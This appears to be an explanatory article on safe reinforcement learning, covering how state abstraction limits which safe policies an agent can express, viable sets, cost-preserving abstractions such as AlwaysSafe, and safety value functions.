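# How state representation determines which safe policies are expressible in reinforcement learning

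## What are a state representation, a safe policy and an expressible policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that carries out tasks. At each step it receives a description of its situation and picks an action, and then the situation changes. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain situations or limit certain unwanted effects while it earns its reward.

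An agent's description of its situation can lose information. A camera image leaves out whatever is behind the camera, a grid map rounds off positions, and a neural network compresses its input. When two situations have the same description, the agent has to treat them alike, which is dangerous if an action that is harmless in one is fatal in the other. We therefore need to ask separately whether a safe policy exists, whether an agent with this description can carry it out, and whether a learning algorithm will find it.

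### States, policies and representations

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that once the current state is known, knowing the earlier history would not improve any prediction of what happens next. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

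The states of the MDP are *ground states*, complete descriptions of the environment. A *state representation* is a function φ that turns the ground state into the policy's input. If φ sends several ground states to one abstract state, it is a *state abstraction*, and the ground states that it makes identical form a *cell*. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that has to walk to the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Only its position along the hall affects which way it should go, so φ can drop its position across the hall, and each cell is then a row of squares across the hall. If there were a hole in the floor on one side, though, the agent would need the dropped coordinate to avoid it.

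When the current observation does not determine the agent's ground state, φ can take the whole history of observations and actions as input. For example, φ could keep only the latest observation, keep the last four, or use a recurrent network to update a running summary.

An *expressible policy* is one in which the action depends only on φ(s). *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of these policies Π_φ. A policy π belongs to Π_φ if, whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), π(a | s₁) = π(a | s₂) for every action a. This condition also applies to randomised policies, which must use the same action probabilities in every ground state of a cell (a set of states with the same value of φ), as a theorem in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms. The same paper shows that if φ′ separates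 every pair of states that φ separates, then every policy expressible on φ has an equivalent on φ′. Merging states can therefore only remove expressible policies. For example, ten ground states and two actions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, but if φ merges the states into five cells, only 2⁵ = 32 of them are expressible.

Merging states can also make a deterministic Markov process look random and non-Markov to the agent. Allen and colleagues give an example with four ground states, two actions and deterministic transitions, in which φ merges two of the states. Suppose the agent has been acting at random and now takes a particular action from the merged state. Given only the current abstract state and this action, it reaches a certain neighbouring state half the time. Given the previous state and action as well, that chance can be 100 per cent. If the agent has since repeated an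 action N times that keeps it in the merged state, the information needed to predict the next state is N + 1 steps back.

### Three requirements that go by the name of safety

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Three kinds of requirement matter most for state representation.

The most popular formulation of safety is the *constrained MDP*, which goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Each step has a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, and the agent maximises reward subject to a bound on expected total cost, E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d. Many versions discount later costs, which changes little here. Wachi and colleagues attribute the formulation's popularity to cost having the same mathematical form as reward. One can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward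 and run an ordinary algorithm on the difference.

A policy can satisfy a bound on expected cost and still exceed that bound in some episodes. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 50 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 0.5. It satisfies a bound of d = 1, even though 1% of its episodes reach 50 times that bound. An *almost-sure constraint* rules this out by requiring P[Σ c(s, a) ≤ d] = 1, which means the total cost must stay within the budget in every episode, except for events of probability zero.

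The strictest requirement is that, with probability one, the ground state s stays outside a *failure set* at every time step. The failure set contains the ground states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a collision or a fall. It's best to check the formula in a given paper to see whether it imposes this requirement, because the "state constraint" listed by Wachi and colleagues is softer. It limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, so some visits are allowed if the limit is above zero.

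The bound on the average, the almost-sure budget and the ban on failure all admit the same policies if each step in the failure set has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and the budget d is zero. This is because a total cost that is never negative and has an average of zero must be zero with probability one. When d is positive, the three requirements can admit different policies, and a representation that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

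### The viable set

An agent must look ahead to stay out of the failure set, because some states outside the set lead to failure whatever the agent does. For example, suppose a car is heading towards a wall on a single-lane road and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but a crash is unavoidable.

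The *viable set* consists of the ground states from which some policy, with full knowledge of the state, avoids the failure set forever with probability one. For the car, these are the combinations of distance and speed that leave room to brake. A viable state need not allow a return to the other viable states. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) describes a toy system with a state from which the agent can avoid failure indefinitely but can never return to the rest of the viable set.

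Every state outside the viable set belongs to the *backward reachable tube*. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes the failure set, where failure has already happened, from the tube, where it is inevitable. *ORN-CBF* (2025), on robots that avoid obstacles, likewise defines the tube as the states from which the system will hit the failure set under any control. These definitions fit a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the states outside the viable set also include those where failure is possible but not inevitable, such as a state where every action carries a one per cent risk of failure and the agent will probably get through. In both cases, no policy can rule out failure from a state in the tube.

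In a finite MDP, elimination finds the viable set. The algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set and repeatedly removes every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are none left to remove. In the car example, it removes the positions from which a crash is unavoidable, starting with those nearest the wall. For continuous systems, engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which propagates a value function backwards in time from the failure set. In *ORN-CBF*, the value function starts as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and once it converges, the states where it is zero or less make up the tube.

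A *viability-preserving action* is one after which the next state is certain to be in the viable set. Every viable state has at least one, or the elimination would have removed it. These actions let us check safety one step at a time. A policy that starts in a viable state is safe exactly when it uses only viability-preserving actions in every viable state it reaches. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states this for deterministic systems, and the argument carries over to random ones. If the policy uses only such actions, it never leaves the viable set, which contains no failures. If it ever gives positive probability to another action, it has some chance of entering the tube, from which no policy avoids failure with certainty.

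Papers use these terms differently. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) follows common usage in calling the set of viable states the "viability kernel", and uses "viable set" for the state-action pairs that preserve viability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every state outside the failure set as "safe", including that of the car ten metres from the wall, whereas the "maximal safe set" in *ORN-CBF* excludes it. The required guarantee also varies. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to avoid failure under any adversarial disturbance, while *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires this only over a finite horizon and with high probability. Two papers can therefore draw different boundaries for the same machine and both be correct.

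### Two junctions that look the same

A representation can make every safe policy inexpressible even when one exists. For example, suppose an agent starts in one of two corridors, a red one that leads to junction A and a blue one that leads to junction B. At A, the left turn leads to a pit, which is the failure set, and the right turn leads to a room where the agent can stay forever. At B, left leads to the room and right leads to the pit. The junctions look identical from the inside, and φ consists of what the agent currently sees, so A and B share a cell.

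With full knowledge of the state, elimination removes only the pit, and both junctions are viable. At A, the only action that preserves viability is turning right, and at B it is turning left.

An agent that acts on φ cannot follow that rule. If it turns left in the shared cell with probability p, it fails with probability p at A and 1 − p at B. If it arrives at A in a fraction q of episodes, its overall chance of failure is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1, and the lowest chance of failure for an expressible policy is the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is zero only if the agent never meets one of the junctions.

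| Rule at the junction | Fails at A | Fails at B | Overall, A in 50% of episodes | Overall, A in 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right after red, left after blue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of safety requirement matters in the last column. If falling into the pit has a cost of 1, the expected cost must be at most 0.05, and nearly all episodes go through A, then "always right" meets the bound and the constrained MDP has an acceptable policy on φ. But the same policy sends the agent into the pit every time the agent comes down the blue corridor, so it violates both the ban on failure and any almost-sure budget below 1. The coin flip never lowers the average failure rate, but it halves the rate at the worse of the two junctions from 100 to 50 per cent, which helps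 if an adversary chooses where the agent starts.

To follow the rule in the bottom row, the agent must remember one bit, the colour of the corridor. Let φ′ be the current view together with that bit. A and B now fall into different cells, so the safe policy is expressible. Using φ′ enlarges the set of policies available to the agent without changing the pit, the turns or the viable set.

This is called perceptual aliasing. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) describes it as more than one state corresponding to the same observation, and says it is why many methods that work in fully observable environments fail elsewhere. Adding memory is an old remedy. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling study a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart cannot observe whether it is loaded, but the right direction halfway along the track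 depends on whether it is. They add a memory bit to the agent's input, along with actions that set and clear it, and one bit is enough to solve the task. It is harder to determine how much memory a safe policy needs in general, since the agent may have to infer the relevant fact from many observations.

### Three ways to end up in the pit

Suppose an agent keeps falling into the pit. The falls alone do not reveal the cause, and the remedy depends on it.

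Sometimes *no safe policy exists*. If both turns at A ended in the pit and the agent could not turn back, elimination would remove A and then the red corridor. No sensor, memory or amount of training would help an agent that started in that corridor. The environment or the starting point would have to change.

It is also possible that *a safe policy exists but is not expressible*, as in the original example with φ. More training doesn't help here either, because the algorithm searches only expressible policies and none of them is safe. The agent needs a different representation. Whether an agent can merge states without causing this problem depends exactly on whether the merged states share viability-preserving actions.

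The remaining possibility is that *a safe policy is expressible but learning does not find it*. Abel writes of good policies in general that "if a good policy cannot even be represented, it certainly cannot be learned", and adds that the converse does not hold. Walsh, Li and Littman give an example in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Suppose φ merges states only if they share an optimal action. The optimal policy is therefore expressible, but Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, can settle on a worse policy when it runs on the abstract states. In their grid world, the horizontal coordinate is enough to express the optimal policy, but standard planning methods that use only this coordinate still get it wrong. This happens because merged states can have the same best action but different values for it, so the algorithm's estimates are averages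 over states with different values. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still succeed. Their result concerns reward, but it also applies to an agent that learns to avoid a pit through penalties, because that agent does the same calculation.

Training can also lead an agent to ignore information that it receives. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this in a maze very similar to the two junctions. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one. The agent's network receives past observations, so a policy that uses the signal is expressible. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the recent behaviour of its current policy, learned to take one path after green and another after purple. Their location then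 revealed the colour, so the network could ignore the signal. When ice was added that pushed agents from one path onto the other, they could no longer choose the correct goal. Performance on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the policy settled.

DQN, which also learns from stored experience of older policies, kept using the signal with a store of 100,000 experiences but got worse on the ice with a store of 10,000. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. The mazes are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the effect appears in realistic settings. Still, the results are strong evidence that a policy can be expressible without being learned, because the network could express the better policy and training moved away from it.

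### "Safe state abstraction" means something else

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task into subtasks and learns a policy for each. In this field, "safe" state abstraction concerns convergence rather than hazards. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives five conditions under which dropping variables is "safe", meaning that his learning algorithm still converges to the policy it would have found with all of them. Its example is a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent can ignore the destination while the taxi is on its way to the pickup. In this task, abstraction cuts the table of values to 632 entries, against 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning and 14,000 for Dietterich's method without abstraction. Under one of the five conditions, called "shielding", the agent need not store values for a subtask in states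 where that subtask can never run. This is unrelated to the shields of safe reinforcement learning, which block dangerous actions.

Dietterich's conditions guarantee a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask is optimal given the subtasks beneath it. Abel's survey incorrectly describes this as a guarantee of global optimality. David Andre and Stuart Russell applied the same idea to ALisp, a language in which a programmer writes part of the policy and leaves the rest to learning. Their version of safe abstraction preserves *hierarchical optimality*, meaning that the policy is the best of all those consistent with the program. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) shows the difference in its own taxi task. The recursively optimal taxi too readily accepted generous passengers bound for remote places, because each subroutine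 did not account for what came after it.

Dietterich's longer account, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, also distinguishes what an agent can express from what it will learn, though for reward rather than safety. It points out that the five conditions guarantee only that the agent can represent the value of any fixed abstract policy. Further proofs are needed to show that the optimal policy is itself an abstract policy and that the algorithm converges to it.

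The two meanings of "safe" can conflict. Suppose the agent in the corridors earns all its reward for reaching the end of the corridor and nothing afterwards, whether or not it falls into the pit. Both turns are then worth zero at both junctions, so merging A and B changes no optimal value and is safe in the sense of preserving value. But the merger also leaves the agent with no policy that stays out of the pit.

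## Which states can be merged without losing every safe policy?

The two junctions cannot share a cell because the safe turn at one is fatal at the other. The same reasoning gives an exact test for any finite MDP. A policy that starts in a viable state is safe exactly when it uses only viability-preserving actions in every state it visits. An expressible policy uses the same actions throughout a cell, so each of those actions must preserve viability in every member of the cell that the policy visits. A cell passes the test only if at least one such action exists.

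The test compares actions and ignores how dangerous the merged states are. Suppose a robot follows a painted line around an indoor track beside a stairwell, and φ merges all its ground states into a single cell, including the failure state at the bottom of the stairs. If "follow the line" keeps the robot on the track from every point of the track, the policy that always follows the line is still safe, because the robot never reaches the bottom of the stairs. By contrast, the two junctions are both viable, but no safe policy survives merging them.

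### Checking a policy is easy and finding one is hard

One can check whether a given policy is safe by tracing the states it reaches and looking at its actions there. Finding a safe policy is harder, because which states the agent visits within a group of merged states depends on its actions in other groups.

Finding a safe deterministic policy that φ can express can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Take a formula made of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The environment picks a clause at random and shows the agent the names of its three variables one at a time, without the conditions. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each. If an answer meets the condition, the agent moves to a safe room for good, and if all three answers miss, it falls into the pit. An agent that sees the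 ground state can always give an answer that meets the condition. If φ keeps only the variable's name, a deterministic policy assigns one truth value to each variable, and it is safe exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the general result that finding an optimal deterministic policy based only on the current observation is NP-complete.

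A stricter test, which is much easier to run, requires each cell to have an action that preserves viability from all of its viable states, whether or not the agent visits them. If every cell passes, one expressible policy is safe from every viable starting state. A representation that fails the test can still allow a safe policy from a particular start. In the puzzle, a variable's cell fails if one clause ends with "x is true" and another ends with "x is false", even though the agent may never reach the last condition of either clause.

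The difficulty also goes away if the agent's current input determines exactly which ground states are possible. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) studies partially observable models of this type. It restricts the agent to "allowable or safe" actions in each observation. One step of its polynomial-time algorithm computes the observations from which a memoryless policy almost surely avoids a losing state. Grid-based shields for continuous systems are similarly conservative. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) counts a grid cell as safe only if the whole cell satisfies the safety property.

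### Why a coin flip does not help

If the visited members of a cell have no viability-preserving action in common, every action fails to preserve viability for at least one of them. A randomised policy must give some action positive probability, so it has some chance of leaving the viable set. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) uses this step in a proof. If a memoryless randomised policy plays an action outside the allowed set, then from some state with the same observation it leaves the region where success is certain.

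Randomising is never necessary when failure must have probability zero. If a randomised policy is safe, one can pick a single action in each cell from those it uses. The resulting deterministic policy is also safe, because it reaches no state and takes no action that the randomised policy couldn't.

Under other requirements, a mixture can do better than any single action. In an example from *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, three states look the same and the agent has to reach a target. A policy that always moves up reaches it with probability 2/3. A policy that moves up with probability p and down otherwise eventually reaches it with certainty from two of the three states, and with probability p from the third. The mixture works because the agent can try again after a wrong move, which it cannot do after falling into a pit. *Partial-Observation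 Stochastic Games* (2011) notes that in partially observable MDPs pure strategies are in general as powerful as randomised ones, so the mixture's advantage here comes from the policy's lack of memory.

Randomizing can also increase reward under a limit on expected cost, even when the agent observes the full state. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other gives zero for both, and expected cost can be at most 0.1. A deterministic policy must take the second action to meet the limit, so it earns nothing, while a policy that takes the first action 10% of the time meets the limit and earns 0.1 on average.

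### Abstractions that preserve reward

Most of the theory of state abstraction concerns reward. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted existing state abstractions into five types, according to what two states must have in common to be merged. Walsh and colleagues summarise what each type guarantees for Q-learning on the merged states.

| Type | What merged states must share | Does Q-learning end with an optimal policy? |
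|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | The reward of each action, and the probability of moving to each cell | Yes |
| Q^π-irrelevance | The long-run value of each action under every policy on the cells | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | Yes, but the value estimates may never settle unless the agent explores with a fixed policy |
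| π*-irrelevance | An optimal action | Not always |

The types run from strictest to loosest, and an abstraction that meets one condition also meets all the looser ones. Abel reports a value loss of zero for the loosest type, meaning that an optimal policy can still be expressed on the merged states. Abel also cites the theorem that this type does not always preserve the optimal policy, because planning on the merged states can fail to find it, as happened in the grid world of Walsh and colleagues.

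Merging states that are only approximately equivalent also causes a bounded loss of reward. If the optimal value of every action differs by at most ε between merged states, Abel's bound on the loss is 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a largest possible value of 10. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives a related bound on the value an agent can lose in one episode by treating each cell as a single state, and proves that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. These bounds don't ensure that an agent can still avoid failure with probability 1 after merging, because two states can have identical reward values and no safe action in common.

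None of the five types is defined in terms of cost, so even the strictest can merge states that differ in it. For example, a delivery robot might arrive at loading bay A or B with equal probability. Driving in fast earns 1, driving in slowly earns 0.8, and the episode then ends. People walk through bay B, so driving in fast there has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The rewards and transitions are the same at both bays, so merging them satisfies model-irrelevance, the strictest type, and therefore the other four. But if the bound on expected cost is zero, a robot that can tell the bays apart can drive fast at A and slowly at B, earning 0.9 on average, while a robot that cannot must drive slowly at both and earns 0.8. If driving slowly at bay A also had a cost of 1, the second robot would have no policy that meets the bound.

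The cost in the merged model is also inaccurate. A planner using the merged bay gives "fast" the average cost of 0.5, so under a bound of 0.25 it would let the robot drive fast half the time. If deliveries later go only to bay B, the true expected cost is 0.5, double the bound. The average depends on how often the agent visits each merged state, and those frequencies can change with the environment or the policy.

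This matters for tools that group states by reward to predict danger. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) train a monitor that watches a Q-learning agent and estimates the probability of a safety violation. They merge states if the agent's value for each action falls into the same bucket. They reject π*-irrelevance as too coarse for safety-critical settings, and model-irrelevance because it requires a model of the environment. On three standard benchmark problems, the monitor accurately predicted violations about halfway through the episode, with few false alarms. They justify merging states by arguing that an agent perceives two states as identical if it assigns them the same values. That is reasonable if a violation also loses reward, as when a crash ends the episode. But the values would be equal at the two loading bays, so the monitor would need other information,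 such as earlier states in the episode, to tell which bay is dangerous.

### Merging by cost instead of reward

The natural fix is to replace reward with cost in the definition of model-irrelevance. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) calls an abstraction *cost-model-irrelevant* if, for each action, any two merged states have the same cost and the same probability of moving to each cell. Merged states may have different rewards.

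Such an abstraction can be constructed from a *factored* MDP, in which the state is a list of variables and the next value of each variable depends only on certain variables, its parents. The construction starts with the variables in the cost function and repeatedly adds the parents of every included variable, under every action, until no new variables appear. These are the ancestors of the cost, and φ keeps only these variables. Two states that agree on the ancestors have the same costs. They also have the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values, because no dropped variable influences a kept one.

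In Simão and colleagues' example of a robot arm that may overheat, the safety model needs to track how often the motor has run in the last hour, but not the location of the arm's target. φ merges nothing if every variable is an ancestor of the cost, and it merges all states into one cell if the cost does not depend on the state. The construction does not always find the smallest abstraction that satisfies the definition.

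Every policy on the cells then has exactly the expected cost that the abstract model predicts. The proof works backwards from the last step, where an action has the same cost in every state of a cell. Suppose the expected cost from step t + 1 onwards depends only on the cell. The expected cost from step t is the action's immediate cost plus the expected cost from step t + 1. By definition, an action has the same immediate cost and the same probability of leading to each next cell from every state in a cell, so the total also depends only on the cell. Xin Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, proves the same for the lowest achievable cost when costs and transitions vary over time.

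Li also notes that the equalities must hold for every action, including those the current policy never takes. In his example, two situations have the same outcome if the agent waits but different outcomes if it acts, so an agent that always waits has no grounds for merging them. This matters especially for abstractions learned from a cautious agent's data, because such data contain few dangerous actions by design.

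Cost-model-irrelevance preserves the probabilities of whole cost sequences as well as the average cost, so a policy on the cells meets an almost-sure budget in the ground MDP if it meets that budget in the abstract one. If every step in the failure set costs 1 and all others cost 0, members of a cell also have the same viability-preserving actions, so the cell passes the merging test. Cost-model-irrelevance is stricter than that test, which needs only one shared action.

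*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a looser condition, under which merged states need only have the same expected long-run cost for each action and policy. The paper proves that a policy defined on the merged states keeps its expected cost when it moves from a simple source task to the full one. The looser condition is enough for a constrained MDP but not for an almost-sure budget. It would allow merging a state that always leads to a cost of 0.5 with one that leads to a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under a budget of 0.5, the agent stays within the limit in every episode from the first state but exceeds it in half of the episodes from the second.

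### What the coarser policy loses

A policy on cost-relevant cells keeps its cost but may get less reward, because the dropped variables can affect reward. Simão and colleagues show this with a six-state example. From the start state, the agent moves to state X with probability p = 0.9 or state Y with probability 0.1, whatever it does. It then picks action a or action b, and the episode ends. In both states, a has cost 1 and b has cost 0. The reward is 1 for taking a in X or b in Y, and 0 otherwise. Expected cost must not exceed 0.1. Cost depends only on the action and the stage of the episode, so the cost-model-irrelevant abstraction merges X and Y.

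An agent that sees the ground state always plays b in Y, where b has zero cost. It uses the whole cost budget in X, where it plays a with probability 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20. An agent that sees only the merged cell must play a with the same probability q in both states. Its expected cost is q, so q can be at most 0.1. At q = 0.1, its expected reward is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18.

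The second agent plays a in Y in 1% of episodes, which accounts for the missing 0.02. It gives up the reward for b in those episodes, losing 0.01 on average, and uses cost budget that could have earned it another 0.01 in X. Both agents satisfy the bound, so a safe policy is expressible on the cells, but the best policy is not.

"Safe" here means that the expected cost stays within the bound. In 10% of episodes, even the agent that sees everything incurs a cost of 1, so it would violate any budget below 1 that had to hold with probability 1.

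### Switching from the abstract policy to the ground policy

AlwaysSafe is designed for an agent that must respect the cost bound while learning. The agent knows the abstract model's costs and transitions between cells exactly. It has to estimate the rewards and the full transition probabilities, and it keeps a confidence interval around each estimate.

At the start of an episode, the algorithm solves a linear program for how often the agent should take each action in each ground state and in each cell. An action's frequency in a cell must equal the sum of its frequencies in the cell's ground states. To encourage exploration, the program can use the most favourable transition probabilities within the confidence intervals, but it applies the cost bound to the cells. The solution gives an *abstract policy* that depends only on the cell and a *ground policy* that depends on the full state.

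The abstract policy satisfies the bound however poor the estimates are, because its cost depends only on the known model, but the ground policy can violate it. In the six-state example, suppose the interval for p runs from 0.8 to 1. The optimistic program uses p = 0.8, so the agent can play a in X with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The true expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the bound of 0.1.

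One remedy is to test the ground policy before using it. The algorithm computes the policy's highest expected cost over all transition probabilities within the intervals. If this worst case is within the bound, the agent uses the ground policy; otherwise, it uses the abstract policy. But a good policy's expected cost usually equals the bound, so even narrow intervals push the worst case over it, and the agent may never switch to the ground policy.

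The other remedy tightens the bound. If the worst case is too high, the algorithm solves the program again with a lower bound, and repeats this until the ground policy meets the original bound or the program has no solution. With an interval from 0.85 to 0.95, the procedure moves towards a probability of 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105 for action a in X, which is safe for every p in the interval. That policy's return is about 0.195, compared with 0.18 for the abstract policy, and it approaches 0.20 as the interval shrinks. Simão and colleagues prove that the abstract policy and both remedies keep every episode's policy within the bound with probability 1 − δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence that the intervals contain the true values.

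The experiments consist of 100 runs in each of three small environments. The first has three states. The agent can stay, with zero cost and zero reward, or move on, with a cost of 1 and a reward equal to the index of the current state. An episode has six steps, and the cost bound is 3. Cost depends only on the action, so the abstraction merges all three states. The second environment is the six-state example.

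| Variant | Three states | Six states |
|---|---|---|
| Ground policy, no test | Within the bound, reached the optimum | Exceeded the bound |
| Abstract policy | Within the bound, below the optimum | Within the bound, below the optimum |
| Ground policy if it passes the test | Within the bound, below the optimum | Never left the abstract policy |
| Same test, bound cut to 90% | Within the bound, below the optimum | Switched after about 500 episodes, still below the optimum |
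| Tightened bound | Within the bound, reached the optimum | Within the bound, reached the optimum |

OptCMDP, an optimistic baseline with no abstract model, earned more reward than the constrained optimum in the three-state environment by breaking the constraint.

The third environment is a 4 × 6 grid with a cliff, where walking near the edge has a cost and the bound is 2. Both coordinates affect the cost, so φ keeps both and merges no states, and the abstract and ground policies are the same. AlwaysSafe stayed within the bound throughout, while OptCMDP exceeded it for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward during learning because it used the cost model to avoid bad routes. Since no states were merged to speed up learning, the benefit came entirely from knowing the safety model.

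All three environments are tiny, and in each the agent receives a correct abstract model. Simão and colleagues list approximate abstract models as future work. In these environments, only the variant with the tightened bound was both safe during learning and optimal at the end. It needed two representations, a coarse one to measure cost and a full one to choose actions.

### Without a known safety model

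Later work relaxes the two demanding parts of AlwaysSafe, the selection of whole variables and the need for exact abstract transitions.

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, merge states by the values of variables. Their running example is an electric taxi that must not run out of battery on its way to a passenger. Its MDP has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. Whether the taxi runs out depends on its battery level and its distance to the charging station, so the ancestor construction would keep both coordinates and the battery level and drop only the passenger's status. Schmidt and colleagues instead break variables into conditions such as "battery at least 3" and look for *causes*, which are minimal sets of conditions that guarantee an effect, for example a high probability of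 running out. They merge states that satisfy the same causes into one cell, so the abstraction may use a variable in one part of the state space and ignore it in another.

On several standard benchmarks, this method produced small models whose optimal policies were nearly optimal in the original MDP. It first has to analyse the whole MDP to find the effects, which takes a lot of computation and means it cannot yet help an agent in an unknown environment. Schmidt and colleagues propose finding causes in a small version of the problem and applying them to larger versions, and report that the causes often still apply.

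*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the transition probabilities are known. The method uses samples to estimate only the probabilities that matter for safety, and gives each a range that contains the true value with high confidence. It then uses these ranges to build a shield. The shield uses only an abstract state and a small memory of its own, while the learning agent may use the full state. The safety constraint limits the probability of violating a safety rule, and the shield enforces it by restricting probability distributions over actions instead of blocking single actions. The shield admits a policy exactly when the policy meets the limit for all transition probabilities within the ranges. In the experiments, shields based on point estimates sometimes broke the limit, while the robust shields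 stayed within it and achieved high rewards as the number of samples grew.

### Keeping unsafe states out of safe cells

An agent that has to discover which states are unsafe can't check in advance that merged states have equal costs. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, use a one-sided rule instead. Every unsafe state the agent has met must fall in a cell labelled unsafe, but a safe state may fall in one too. Their algorithm looks for a minimal set of boxes that covers all known unsafe states and at most a fixed fraction of the known safe ones. It starts by treating the whole state space as safe, and splits a box when the agent finds a new unsafe state in it.

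To reduce the number of cells, the algorithm also merges neighbouring boxes that have the same label, provided that each action has nearly the same probability of leading to a safe or an unsafe cell from both. This second condition is a relaxed form of cost-model-irrelevance. The one-sided rule would allow the two junctions to be merged, since both count as safe, but the second condition forbids it because turning left leads to the pit from A and to the room from B. However, the condition covers only the next step, so the algorithm can merge a state where a car still has room to brake with one where it is already certain to crash, as long as the car doesn't hit the wall at the next step from either state.

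The abstraction shows where the danger lies, while the agent's policy still uses the full state. If the agent violates its safety requirement too often, a model checker extracts a *counterexample*, a minimal part of the abstract MDP in which the violation occurs. The agent then trains in a simulation of that part, with a penalty for unsafe states, before returning to the real environment. In Ji and Filieri's preliminary experiments, this reduced violations by an average of 40.3% compared with standard Q-learning and DQN, and by 29.1% compared with earlier methods, with similar rewards. The agent still reaches unsafe states during training, because the abstraction can't show an unsafe state until the agent has visited it.

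## Why does a coarser state make more situations look unsafe?

The tests for merging states compare actions that preserve viability, so they assume the viable set is already known. In practice, engineers have to compute it using some representation of the state, such as a few chosen variables or a grid. If that representation is coarse, the computation must allow for the worst ground state in each cell. The viable set doesn't change, but the computation can prove fewer states viable.

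### Computing the viable set

Elimination gives a yes or no for each state. A value function also shows how close the agent will come to failure. Give every state a margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative exactly in the failure set. Let V(s) be the smallest margin that the agent will ever meet from s if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. A state is viable if V(s) is zero or more. (*ORN-CBF* counts zero as unsafe.) In a deterministic environment, V satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

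V(s) = min( l(s), max over actions a of V(s′) ), where s′ is the state that follows a.

Here the worst moment sets the value, so reaching open road after a collision doesn't raise it. The ordinary Bellman equation instead adds up rewards, so later rewards can make up for a bad moment.

We can solve the equation by starting with V = l and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Suppose a trolley is rolling towards a line that it must not cross. Its state is its speed and its distance from the line, both whole numbers, and the margin is that distance. At each step the trolley either brakes, which lowers its speed by one, or coasts, which keeps its speed the same, and then moves forward by that speed.

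| Distance, speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

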